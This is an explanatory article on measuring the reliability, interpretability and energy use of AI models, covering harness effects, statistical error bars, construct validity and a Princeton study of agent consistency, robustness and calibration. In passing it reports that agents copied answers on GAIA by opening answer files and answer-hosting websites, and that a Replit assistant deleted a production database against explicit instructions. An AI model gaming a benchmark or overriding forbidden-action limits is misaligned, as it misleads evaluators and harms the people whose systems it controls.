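# Standardised metrics for the reliability, interpretability and energy use of AI models

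## What a comparable metric is, and what the three properties are

Standardised metrics for artificial intelligence are agreed rules for measuring AI models. If the rules are good, two people who measure the same model get about the same number, and others can compare it with the number for another model. Most of the models covered here are language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text how to read a request and write a reply. They read and write in tokens, units of text about the size of a word or part of one. Some are also used as agents, which carry out tasks with tools, for instance by running commands on a computer or searching the web.

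How a developer releases a model determines who can measure it. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run the model on their own machines and meter the electricity it uses. A closed model stays on servers its developer controls, so outsiders can only send it requests and read the replies.

A metric is a rule that turns observations of a model into a number, such as the share of questions it gets right. That share depends on the questions, the number of attempts, the settings and the machine, so a protocol is needed to fix these conditions. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a protocol and a scoring rule. For example, GSM8K is a benchmark of school mathematics problems, and a model's score is the share of its final answers that exactly match the answer key.

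### Reliability, interpretability and energy use

*A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024), a report from the UK's national measurement institute, defines reliability as performing consistently well, as expected, in normal circumstances. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) goes further, requiring a reliability claim to have a definition of failure, the operating conditions it covers, and evidence.

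Accuracy does not capture reliability. Imagine two models that each process 90% of a company's invoices correctly. One always fails on the tenth that are handwritten, while the other fails on a random tenth. If the company knows about the handwriting problem, it can send those invoices to a clerk and leave the rest to the first model, but it has to check everything the second model processes. Researchers who have proposed twelve reliability metrics submitted their findings to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

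Businesses that buy AI systems are the obvious users of such numbers. MLCommons, an industry consortium, asks whether a vision system must score 99.9%, 99.99% or higher before anyone trusts it to inspect an oil pipeline. MLCommons builds benchmarks and so benefits from demand for them, but a pipeline operator would ask the same question.

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model arrives at its output. Levene and colleagues separate it from explainability, which concerns why the model gave one particular output, though they note that people usually use both words for how understandable a model is. Developers want interpretability so they can find faults, and doctors want it so they can decide whether to believe a diagnosis. A regulator may want to know why a system turned someone down. These people need different things. Levene and colleagues point out that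 an explanation a clinician follows may mean nothing to the patient.

Energy use is the electricity a model consumes to do a stated amount of work, such as writing one reply. The unit is the joule, or the watt-hour, which equals 3,600 joules. Operators pay for the electricity, companies with emissions targets have to account for it, and grid planners have to supply it.

### Four conditions for comparing two numbers

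*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) describes AI evaluation as a field of "largely incommensurable practices and incomparable results". If a research group calls its system more interpretable using a metric it devised itself, other groups cannot check that claim against their own systems.

The numbers for two models can be compared only if they measure the same quantity, were taken under the same conditions, and are each reported with their uncertainty. The metric must also have construct validity, meaning that it measures the property it is named after.

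Companies can easily break the "same quantity" condition without noticing. One may count only the electricity its chips use while another includes the cooling of the building, and both will publish the result as "energy per reply". Success rates have the same problem. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it will solve the task at least once in five attempts about 97% of the time. A company could report either figure as the success rate.

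### Testers measure a configuration

Testing models under the same conditions is hard because nobody can test a model on its own. Someone has to write the prompt, choose the settings and decide how to read the answer. An agent also needs a scaffold (or harness), the software that gives the model its tools, feeds the results back and trims the conversation when it grows too long. The tester therefore measures a configuration, which is the model together with its settings, surrounding software and hardware.

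These choices can change a score substantially. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 setups, all of them in ordinary use. The setups differed in the order of the options, the format of the prompt, and the scoring method, which was whether the tester took the answer from the model's text or from the probability it assigned to each option. One model, gemma4-31b, scored anywhere from 31% to 89%. Four of the 12 models came first under at least one setup, but two of them accounted for 24 of the 26 first places, and the other two won once each, by one question and by three. The scoring method had the largest effect, and papers often don't report it.

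An agent's benchmark score also depends on the hardware it runs on. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from the AI company Anthropic, tested the same model, scaffold and tasks under different limits on computing resources. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the tightest and the most generous limits. Under tight limits, the system shut down some runs because of a momentary spike in memory use. Under generous ones, the agent could install large software packages and solve tasks it couldn't solve otherwise, so the limits changed what the benchmark measured. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 percentage points unless the setups are documented and matched.

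Researchers disagree about how much the scaffold matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that on a related benchmark's leaderboard, one model's scores under different scaffolds typically span 15.6 points, compared with 5.4 points for repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold. But in a controlled test reported in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as running the same scaffold again.

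The controlled test is better evidence of cause than the leaderboard, because leaderboard entries come from different teams at different dates and differ in many other ways. But even in the controlled test, some pairings of model and scaffold shifted the pass rate, up or down depending on the model. This complicates ranking models, because no fixed correction can remove an effect that helps one model and hurts another.

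Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculated how well rankings on 22 agent benchmarks would hold up under fresh conditions. Their coefficient divides the variance due to real differences by the sum of that variance and the noise, so 1 means a ranking would hold up perfectly. It ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for model-and-scaffold pairs, and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models considered apart from their scaffolds.

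Adding tasks would barely raise the coefficient. Suppose the variance between models is 1, the variance from how well particular scaffolds suit particular models is also 1, and the benchmark uses two scaffolds. Averaging over the two scaffolds halves the second variance to 0.5, so the coefficient cannot exceed 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67, however many tasks the testers add. For the real benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues calculated that infinitely many similar tasks would raise the coefficient by at most 0.097. A published agent score is good evidence about the model and scaffold that produced it, but often poor evidence about the model alone. For reliability, Pan and colleagues conclude that when a prompt, tool or model changes, the owner has to retest whatever the change affects.

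### How much of a gap is chance

Suppose that model A gets 160 of 200 questions right (80%) and model B gets 168 right (84%). Is B better?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones. The score then estimates the share of the whole pool that the model would get right, and the standard error is the typical size of the miss. A single question, scored 1 or 0, has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a right answer. Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n, and the square root gives the standard error:

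- Model A: √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 points.
- Model B: √(0.84 × 0.16 / 200) = 0.026, or 2.6 points.

If the two models were tested on separate sets of 200 questions, the variances add, and the standard error of the gap is √(0.0283² + 0.0259²) = 0.038, or 3.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 4-point gap, from −3.5 to +11.5 points, so it includes zero. Two equally good models would produce a gap of 4 points or more, in either direction, about three times in ten. Each model would need to answer about 700 questions for a gap of this size to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

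Giving both models the same questions helps, because an easy draw then flatters both of them and drops out of the difference. Only the questions on which they disagree carry information. The variance of the gap becomes the share of disagreements minus the square of the gap, divided by n. How much this narrows the interval depends on how alike the models are:

| Design | Only A right | Only B right | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval |
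|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate questions | – | – | 3.8 points | −3.5 to +11.5 |
| Same questions, moderately similar models | 11 | 19 | 2.7 points | −1.3 to +9.3 |
| Same questions, very similar models | 2 | 10 | 1.7 points | +0.7 to +7.3 |

The scores are 80% and 84% in every row, but the tester can conclude that B is better only in the last row. The middle row is closer to what happens in practice. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually about equal to the variance of one model's score. Here, that would give a standard error of 2.8 points. So 200 questions are not normally enough to establish that a four-point difference is real, even when both models answer the same questions.

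Language models often answer the same question differently when asked again. Wang found that in paired comparisons, where both models answer the same questions, this variation typically adds more noise than the choice of questions does. Averaging several answers to each question removes much of the noise from this variation. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant gap between two models is 11 points when they answer separate questions once each. Pairing reduces it to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. Agents need repeated runs too. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that a single-run score moved by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

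All of these formulas assume that questions are independent, but benchmark questions often aren't. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several questions at once. When Miller accounted for this grouping in real data, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34.

Evaluators must also first choose what the score should describe. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the agency's February 2026 statistical guide (NIST AI 800-3), defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark and "generalized accuracy" as performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider uncertainty because they account for chance in which questions were selected for the benchmark. Two models may therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy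 but not in generalized accuracy. Someone who cares only about a fixed list, such as the published questions of a driving theory test, needs benchmark accuracy. Most buyers do not have such a list and should ask for generalized accuracy.

The guide also demonstrates the generalized linear mixed model, a technique that is common in other sciences but rare in AI. It jointly estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. It requires more assumptions about the data but usually gives a narrower interval. NIST tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The results include a real instance of the reliability difference in the invoice example. The models averaged roughly the same score, 83%, on two sets of tasks, one about reading small tables and one about spotting invalid arguments. But their answers to a given table question were more consistent from attempt to attempt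 than their answers to a given logic question.

### Construct validity

A precise metric is useless if it measures the wrong thing, just as a bathroom scale accurate to the gram does not help you measure someone's height.

Construct validity comes from psychology, where researchers test for things like intelligence that they cannot measure directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classic checks. Convergent validity requires tests of the same ability to agree with one another, so a model that does well on one benchmark of mathematical reasoning should do well on the others. Discriminant validity requires tests of different abilities to agree less closely. If a mathematics benchmark tracked vocabulary tests as closely as it tracked other mathematics tests, it would be hard to say what it measured.

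Benchmark makers often skip this work. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers read the 445 articles that introduced a language-model benchmark, out of 46,114 from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the 445, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

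These percentages are approximate. Agreement was only moderate on the 46 articles that two people reviewed (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The reviewers also left out articles solely about speed or energy consumption, so the findings do not apply to energy metrics. Still, only 16.0% of the benchmarks offered a statistical way to tell a real difference from chance, and that figure would have to be badly wrong for most benchmarks to have offered one.

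Two examples from the review show how validity fails. AIME is a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A benchmark built from those questions will not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, but models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the published ones were in the training data. A high score also supports only a claim about school problems, though people often read it as a measure of "reasoning" in general.

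### Absolute scales, rankings and relative grades

Even a valid number supports only some conclusions, depending on its type of scale. The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens set out the standard classification of scales in 1946, and three of its types matter for comparing AI models.

An absolute scale, which Stevens called a ratio scale, has a fixed unit and a true zero. Energy is the clear example. A reply that takes 2 watt-hours uses twice as much energy as one that takes 1, and the figures can be added, averaged, or multiplied by a million replies a day to get a daily total.

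A ranking shows the order of models but not how far apart they are. Three models that use 1.0, 1.1 and 9.0 watt-hours per reply rank first, second and third, and so would three that use 1.0, 8.9 and 9.0. Averaging ranks across several tests is risky because it treats the gap between adjacent ranks as always the same size.

A relative grade depends on the other models on the list. If five stars go to the most efficient fifth, an older model can drop to four stars when more efficient models are added, even if its own energy use has not changed. Such a grade helps a buyer choose from the current list, but it cannot show whether models are improving, and it cannot be compared with grades from another list. Existing star ratings for energy use are relative in this way.

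A score of 80% means twice as many correct answers as 40% on the same test, but not twice the ability, because the score depends on how hard the questions are. A ten-point gain from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of a model's errors, while one from 89% to 99% removes ten elevenths of them. Statistical models that estimate an underlying ability do not solve this problem, because they do not give ability a fixed scale like those for size and time. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains that some researchers hold that such an ability scale can be stretched or squeezed in any way that preserves the order and still fit the data equally well.

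The three properties differ widely in this respect. Energy already has a unit, and the remaining questions are which equipment to include and who may take the measurement. No instrument measures reliability, but anyone with access to the system can estimate its failure rate by repeated trials. A failure rate is a proportion with a true zero, so a model that fails on 1% of tasks fails half as often as one that fails on 2%, provided that the tasks, the conditions and the definition of failure are the same.

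Interpretability has neither. Levene and colleagues find no clear consensus on how to measure it, and the person who receives the explanation remains the main judge of its quality. Standards bodies can define the word, but that would not give it a unit of measurement. This could change. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that many scales rest on consensus about reference points, as temperature does on freezing and boiling water. But a common temperature scale was worth agreeing on because thermometers of different makes rise together in the same warm bath. Researchers would first have to show that scores on different interpretability tests also rise and fall together.

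## Measuring reliability: consistency, robustness and knowing when one is wrong

The two models in the invoice example had the same accuracy, but one failed predictably and the other at random. Accuracy doesn't measure that difference or whether a model gives any warning when it is wrong, so both need separate metrics.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes the twelve metrics that Princeton submitted to NIST. Four measure consistency, three measure robustness, and three measure predictability, which is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. The other two measure how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm follows, and they are not counted in the overall score. Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

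Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can calculate this for an AI agent yet. An agent may meet any web page or instruction, so its conditions are not fixed. It is also unclear whether a correct result reached unsafely is a failure. Pan and colleagues would count it as one. They would also count an agent as reliable when it notices a gap in its own reasoning and asks a human for help. Most of the twelve metrics rest on a simpler test of whether the agent completed the task as the benchmark defines it.

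### Consistency

To measure outcome consistency, a tester runs each task K times and records p, the share of runs that succeed. The task's score is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if exactly half succeed.

Two agents can both be 70% accurate but differ in consistency. Agent A always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the rest, so its probability p of solving a given task is always 1 or 0, and its outcome consistency is 1. Agent B solves each task with probability 0.7, so its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.7 − 1)², or 0.16.

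Pass^k measures an agent's consistency as the chance that it succeeds in all k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts.

| Metric | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.16 |
| pass^5 (all five attempts succeed) | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| pass@5 (at least one succeeds) | 0.70 | 0.998 |

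B scores far better than A on pass@5 and far worse on pass^5. Pass@5 is the relevant figure for a programmer who has an automatic test for the right answer, because they can run B five times and keep whatever passes. An airline handling refund requests needs pass^5, since each passenger gets one attempt and passengers with the same claim should get the same answer. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cites results from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, in which agents succeeded on 60% of single attempts but on only 25% of tasks across repeated trials. If those agents had behaved like A, both figures would have been 60%.

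Neither metric is enough alone. An agent that fails every task every time has an outcome consistency of 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. Its pass^k is 0, which is more sensible, but pass^k mixes accuracy and consistency. A pass^5 of 0.70 could come from agent A or from an agent that solves each task 93% of the time.

The number of runs also has to be standardised. After a single run, p can only be 1 or 0, so every agent looks perfectly consistent. With K independent runs, the average estimate equals the true score plus (1 − true score) / K. For agent B and five runs, that is 0.16 + 0.84 / 5, or about 0.33, which is twice the true value. Ten runs would give 0.24 and fifty would give 0.18. A developer could raise its score by using fewer runs. To prevent this, everyone could use the same K or correct the score with (K × score − 1) / (K − 1), which gives 0.16 for agent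 B on average.

Rabanser and colleagues got this formula wrong at first. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public results page, the preprint's version gave 0 to every task whose runs did not all succeed or all fail, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored no better than one that succeeded three times. Four readers independently spotted the mistake, and four successes out of five now score 0.36. Outcome scores from before the correction, including the range of 30% to 75% in the early publicity, are not comparable with current ones.

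Two trajectory metrics compare the actions an agent takes across runs. For example, a coding agent might search, read, edit and test in one run, and search, edit, read and test in the next.

- **Distribution** compares how often each type of action occurs. The score is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. The two runs have the same mix, so they score 1.
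- **Sequence** compares the order. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the average from 1. Here two of the four steps have to change, so the score is 0.5.

An auditor might care about the order even when both runs succeed, because a different order can fail in a different way and is harder to undo.

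Resource consistency covers cost, time and calls to other software. For each one, the tester divides the standard deviation across runs by the mean. The score is e raised to minus the average ratio, so if the ratios average 0.5, the score is e^(−0.5), or 0.61. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one request and 50,000 on an identical one, which makes it very hard to budget for.

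### Robustness

All three robustness metrics have the same form: accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal conditions, with a cap at 1.

- **Fault robustness** uses accuracy when tools time out or return errors.
- **Environment robustness** uses accuracy when the format of the data or tools changes but the content does not, as when a database renames a field or writes dates differently.
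- **Prompt robustness** uses accuracy when the instructions have the same meaning in different words.

An agent that drops from 80% to 68% when users rephrase their requests has a prompt robustness of 68 / 80, or 0.85.

Capping the ratio at 1 can make an agent look slightly fragile when it isn't. Suppose rephrasing makes no real difference to an agent, but the measured ratio is, by chance, 0.9 half the time and 1.1 the other half. The cap turns 1.1 into 1, so the average score is 0.95 instead of 1. The error is larger in small tests because chance affects their results more.

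Dividing by normal accuracy also makes weak agents look more robust than they are, because they have little accuracy to lose. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page reports that this small Anthropic model from 2024 solved 20.5% of the τ-bench tasks, with a robustness of 0.98 and an outcome consistency of 0.76. On the same tasks, Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page gives that OpenAI model an accuracy of 60.3%, a robustness of 0.92 and an outcome consistency of 0.80. The Haiku model's higher robustness does not make it the better choice for an airline agent. If an agent solves nothing under normal conditions, the ratio is 0 / 0, which is undefined.

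### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A fallible agent is much easier to use if it can identify when it is likely to be wrong. The three predictability metrics compare the agent's stated confidence in each task, c, with the result, y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

- **Calibration** is agreement between confidence and the actual rate of success. The tester sorts tasks into groups with similar confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The score is 1 minus the average gap, with larger groups counting for more.
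- **Discrimination** is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. Guessing gives 0.5 if ties count as half.
- **The Brier score** here is 1 minus the average of (c − y)². It reflects both of the other qualities, and an agent does best on average by stating its true belief.

The three can disagree completely. Each of these imaginary agents solves 70% of its tasks:

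| What the agent states | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every task | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 100% on every task | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 60% on each success, 40% on each failure | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

Discrimination matters more than calibration when dividing work between an agent and a person. The agent that always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding which answers to check. The agent in the last row is badly calibrated, but a company could catch every mistake by accepting all answers with confidence above 50% and sending the rest to a person.

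The middle row shows a weakness in the metrics. If an agent always claims to be certain, its calibration and Brier scores both equal its accuracy. It will therefore seem better at recognising its own errors each time its developer makes it more capable, even though it still gives no warning of failure.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, read files and run calculations. Software checks its short answers for an exact match. In the second, τ-bench, the agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer and succeeds if the booking database ends up in the right state. They used 26 of its 50 airline tasks and left out the rest, which had known errors.

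Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable next token. Runs still differ at this setting, partly because servers group requests differently, which causes small rounding differences that can change a token. The model GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task, imitating the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users. The researchers also altered data formats and injected faults into tool calls. At the end of each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

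These are the ranges across the 15 agents in Princeton's tracker, averaged over the two benchmarks:

| Metric | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Trajectory consistency, distribution | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Trajectory consistency, sequence | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Resource consistency | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Fault robustness | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Environment robustness | 0.82 | 1.00 |
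| Prompt robustness | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.43 | 0.84 |

Agents tended to pick the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a problem. Consistency also varies with the kind of task. On Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model's overall consistency is 0.84 on τ-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA, where the agent can search the whole web.

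Twelve of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 for fault robustness, while prompt robustness varied much more. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but have trouble with rephrased requests. The design of the test may explain much of this difference. The researchers injected a fault into 20% of calls, but in their published pseudocode the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, before it passes an error to the agent. The agent would therefore see a fault in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 of calls, or 2.1%. In a task with ten calls, it would see no faults about four times in five, so the high scores are weak evidence that agents handle failures well.

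Rephrasing hurt several models more on GAIA than on τ-bench. According to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 69% of its normal accuracy on GAIA after rephrasing, compared with 83% on τ-bench. An airline agent on τ-bench has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading often does no harm. On GAIA, the same misreading can lead the agent to run a different search, and each later step builds on the mistake.

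Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, whereas discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. For some models, the calibration gain comes from accuracy alone. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most accurate agent in the study, was right on 79.2% of GAIA attempts and had a calibration of 0.79, the same score it would have received by reporting full confidence every time. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 46.7% and had a calibration of 0.63, well above what it would have scored that way. Discrimination fell from 0.77 in the older model to 0.57 in the newer one, so the older model's confidence would have been a better guide to which GAIA answers to check.

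GPT-5.5's confidence predicted its failures on τ-bench better than GPT-5.2's did. Princeton's *GPT-5.5* page shows an accuracy of 79.5%, a calibration of 0.89 and a discrimination of 0.72 for the newer model. GPT-5.2 had a calibration of 0.73 and a discrimination of 0.57.

All of these confidence figures come from asking the agent how confident it is. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, objects that the wording of the question can manipulate the answers. Rabanser and colleagues reply that most customers of a closed model have no other method, because they cannot see its internal probabilities and would need labelled data to train a separate predictor. That is a good reason to measure self-reported confidence, but the exact wording of the question then becomes part of the protocol.

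### Are the gains in reliability small?

The study's main claim is that reliability has improved only slightly while accuracy has climbed. Reliability here means the equally weighted average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score.

Since the preprint, Princeton has added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 to the tracker. It reports that the trend holds and that all four models are noticeably more accurate, with small reliability gains on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors. The newest model in the tracker dates from May 2026, so the finding does not cover models released since.

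Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* provides some evidence about one later model family. It compared GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5 on 711 private business workflows. GPT-5.6 scored lower in every matched configuration, even though two of the new models beat GPT-5.5 on most public agent benchmarks. In some workflows where GPT-5.5 reliably succeeded, GPT-5.6 reliably failed, usually by taking extra actions or writing a wrong value. Outcome consistency would not detect that change, because steady success and steady failure get the same score. Toloka runs its own model leaderboard, so it has an interest in showing that public benchmarks miss things.

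Reliability gains still lag behind accuracy gains, but by much less when both are measured by the distance left to a perfect score. The least reliable agent in the tracker has a reliability score of 0.69 and an accuracy of 16.7%, while the most reliable has 0.87 and 74.6%. The raw reliability gain looks small because even poor agents do well on robustness, which gives them a high starting score. Compared with the least reliable agent, the most reliable one has a 58% smaller reliability shortfall and a 70% lower error rate.

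Reliability and accuracy are also less separate than the study's framing suggests. Across the 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Most of this comes from the Brier score, whose correlation with accuracy is 0.93, compared with 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness. To learn something that accuracy does not already show, it is better to look at consistency, prompt robustness and discrimination separately.

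In *New Paper*, an essay on the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that although reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy, its progress is not necessarily slow. They note that agents would be fully reliable in three years if the trend continued in a straight line. They doubt that it will, because they expect going from 90% to 99% reliability to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

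The tests are also small. With 26 tasks, an agent that solves 80% of them and gets the same result on each task every time has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and running each task five times does not reduce it. The researchers used only one scaffold per benchmark, and another scaffold could give a model a different profile. The tracker is better evidence for the broad pattern than for the exact order of agents whose scores differ by a few hundredths.

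### When the answer key is wrong

Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 τ-bench tasks, which had wrong answer keys, contradictory policies or ambiguous descriptions. Princeton scored several models on all 50 tasks and on the 26 sound ones. The figures below come from its *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page for all 50 tasks, the matching page for the 26, its *Agent* page for OpenAI's o1, and its page for Google. Predictability means the Brier score.

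| Model | Accuracy, 50 tasks | Accuracy, 26 tasks | Predictability, 50 tasks | Predictability, 26 tasks | Robustness, 50 tasks | Robustness, 26 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 51.6% | 67.7% | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| o1 | 49.6% | 72.3% | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.8% | 71.8% | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.2% | 59.0% | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

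Predictability rose for all four models. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident if an error in the answer key causes it to be marked wrong. GPT-5.2's calibration rose from 0.68 to 0.81, as large a change as a developer might hope for from a new model. The 24 tasks may also have been harder than the rest, which could explain some of the rise.

Robustness barely changed for GPT-5.2 and o1, and it fell for both Gemini models. Consistency did not improve reliably across agents either. This may be because agents fail an impossible task on every run, which earns them a perfect outcome consistency score on that task. A broken benchmark can therefore raise an agent's consistency score while making the agent look worse at judging its own performance.

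Princeton found that agents taking the GAIA benchmark could open a file containing the correct answer, could tell from file paths that they were taking a well-known benchmark, and often went straight to websites that host the answers. A missing software component also made every task with an Excel spreadsheet fail. Princeton has fixed these problems, but earlier GAIA results may reflect copied answers.

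The maintainers of τ-bench now mark the original version as outdated, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, and Future AGI, a vendor, counts more than 75 task fixes in the 2026 version. A τ-bench score is hard to interpret without the version and the list of tasks.

### Is reliability redundant, and is consistency always good?

Separate reliability metrics are useful because equally accurate agents can still differ, as the two invoice models did. One objection is that capable agents will not need these metrics, since an agent that is always right is automatically consistent and can truthfully claim certainty on every task. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect agents but reply that current ones are far from perfect. According to the essay, unpredictable errors stop mattering in unsupervised, high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and agents built on language models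 are not on track to reach that level.

The objection is correct for some metrics well before that point. An agent with accuracy a cannot have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)². At 70% accuracy, the minimum is 0.16, so agent B is as inconsistent as its accuracy allows. At 99%, the minimum is 0.96, so the metric can hardly distinguish between agents. Calibration also becomes uninformative, because an agent that always claims certainty would score 0.99.

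High accuracy does not guarantee discrimination or prompt robustness. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refund requests a day and gets 99% of them right. If its ten mistakes are usually among the 50 answers it is least sure of, one clerk can catch most of them by checking only those 50. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, somebody has to check all 1,000 or accept the errors. An agent that is 99% accurate on a benchmark's wording could also do much worse when customers phrase their requests differently.

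The other objection is that consistency is sometimes a defect. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well but be useless. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and suggest that users leave out or reweight any metric that conflicts with their purpose. This works for a single buyer but makes a standard overall score harder to defend, since a bank and an advertising agency would want to weight the metrics differently. Even for one task, consistency can be desirable on some metrics and not others. A company may want its coding agent to succeed every time without requiring it to follow the same steps, because an agent that can complete a task in several ways may cope better when one of them is blocked.

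## Measuring rare failures and success on long tasks

Accuracy counts every failure equally, but some failures cost far more than others. Suppose an airline is choosing between two refund agents. Agent A fails on 2% of requests, and each failure costs $5 of a clerk's time. Agent B fails on 1%, but one in a hundred of its failures refunds everyone on the flight, at a cost of $50,000, while the rest cost $5 each. Failures cost the airline an average of 10 cents per request with A and about $5.05 with B, although B has the higher accuracy.

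B's expensive failure happens on 1 request in 10,000, so a test of 1,000 requests would miss it about 90% of the time. A live service with 1,000 requests a day would encounter it about every ten days. Rabanser and colleagues cite a real failure of this kind, in which an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

### How many clean runs are enough

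Suppose a system fails with probability p on each run, independently of the other runs. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
- For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

If a system completes n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 47,000 runs in total.

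The rule assumes that the runs are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the tester notices every failure. If the grading software misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. The Princeton study ran 26 airline tasks five times each, and these runs aren't independent because repeating a task reveals little about other tasks. If an agent passed all 130 runs, treating them as independent would put the upper bound on its failure rate at 2.3%, while counting only the 26 tasks would put it at about 11%.

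### Targets in aviation and industrial safety

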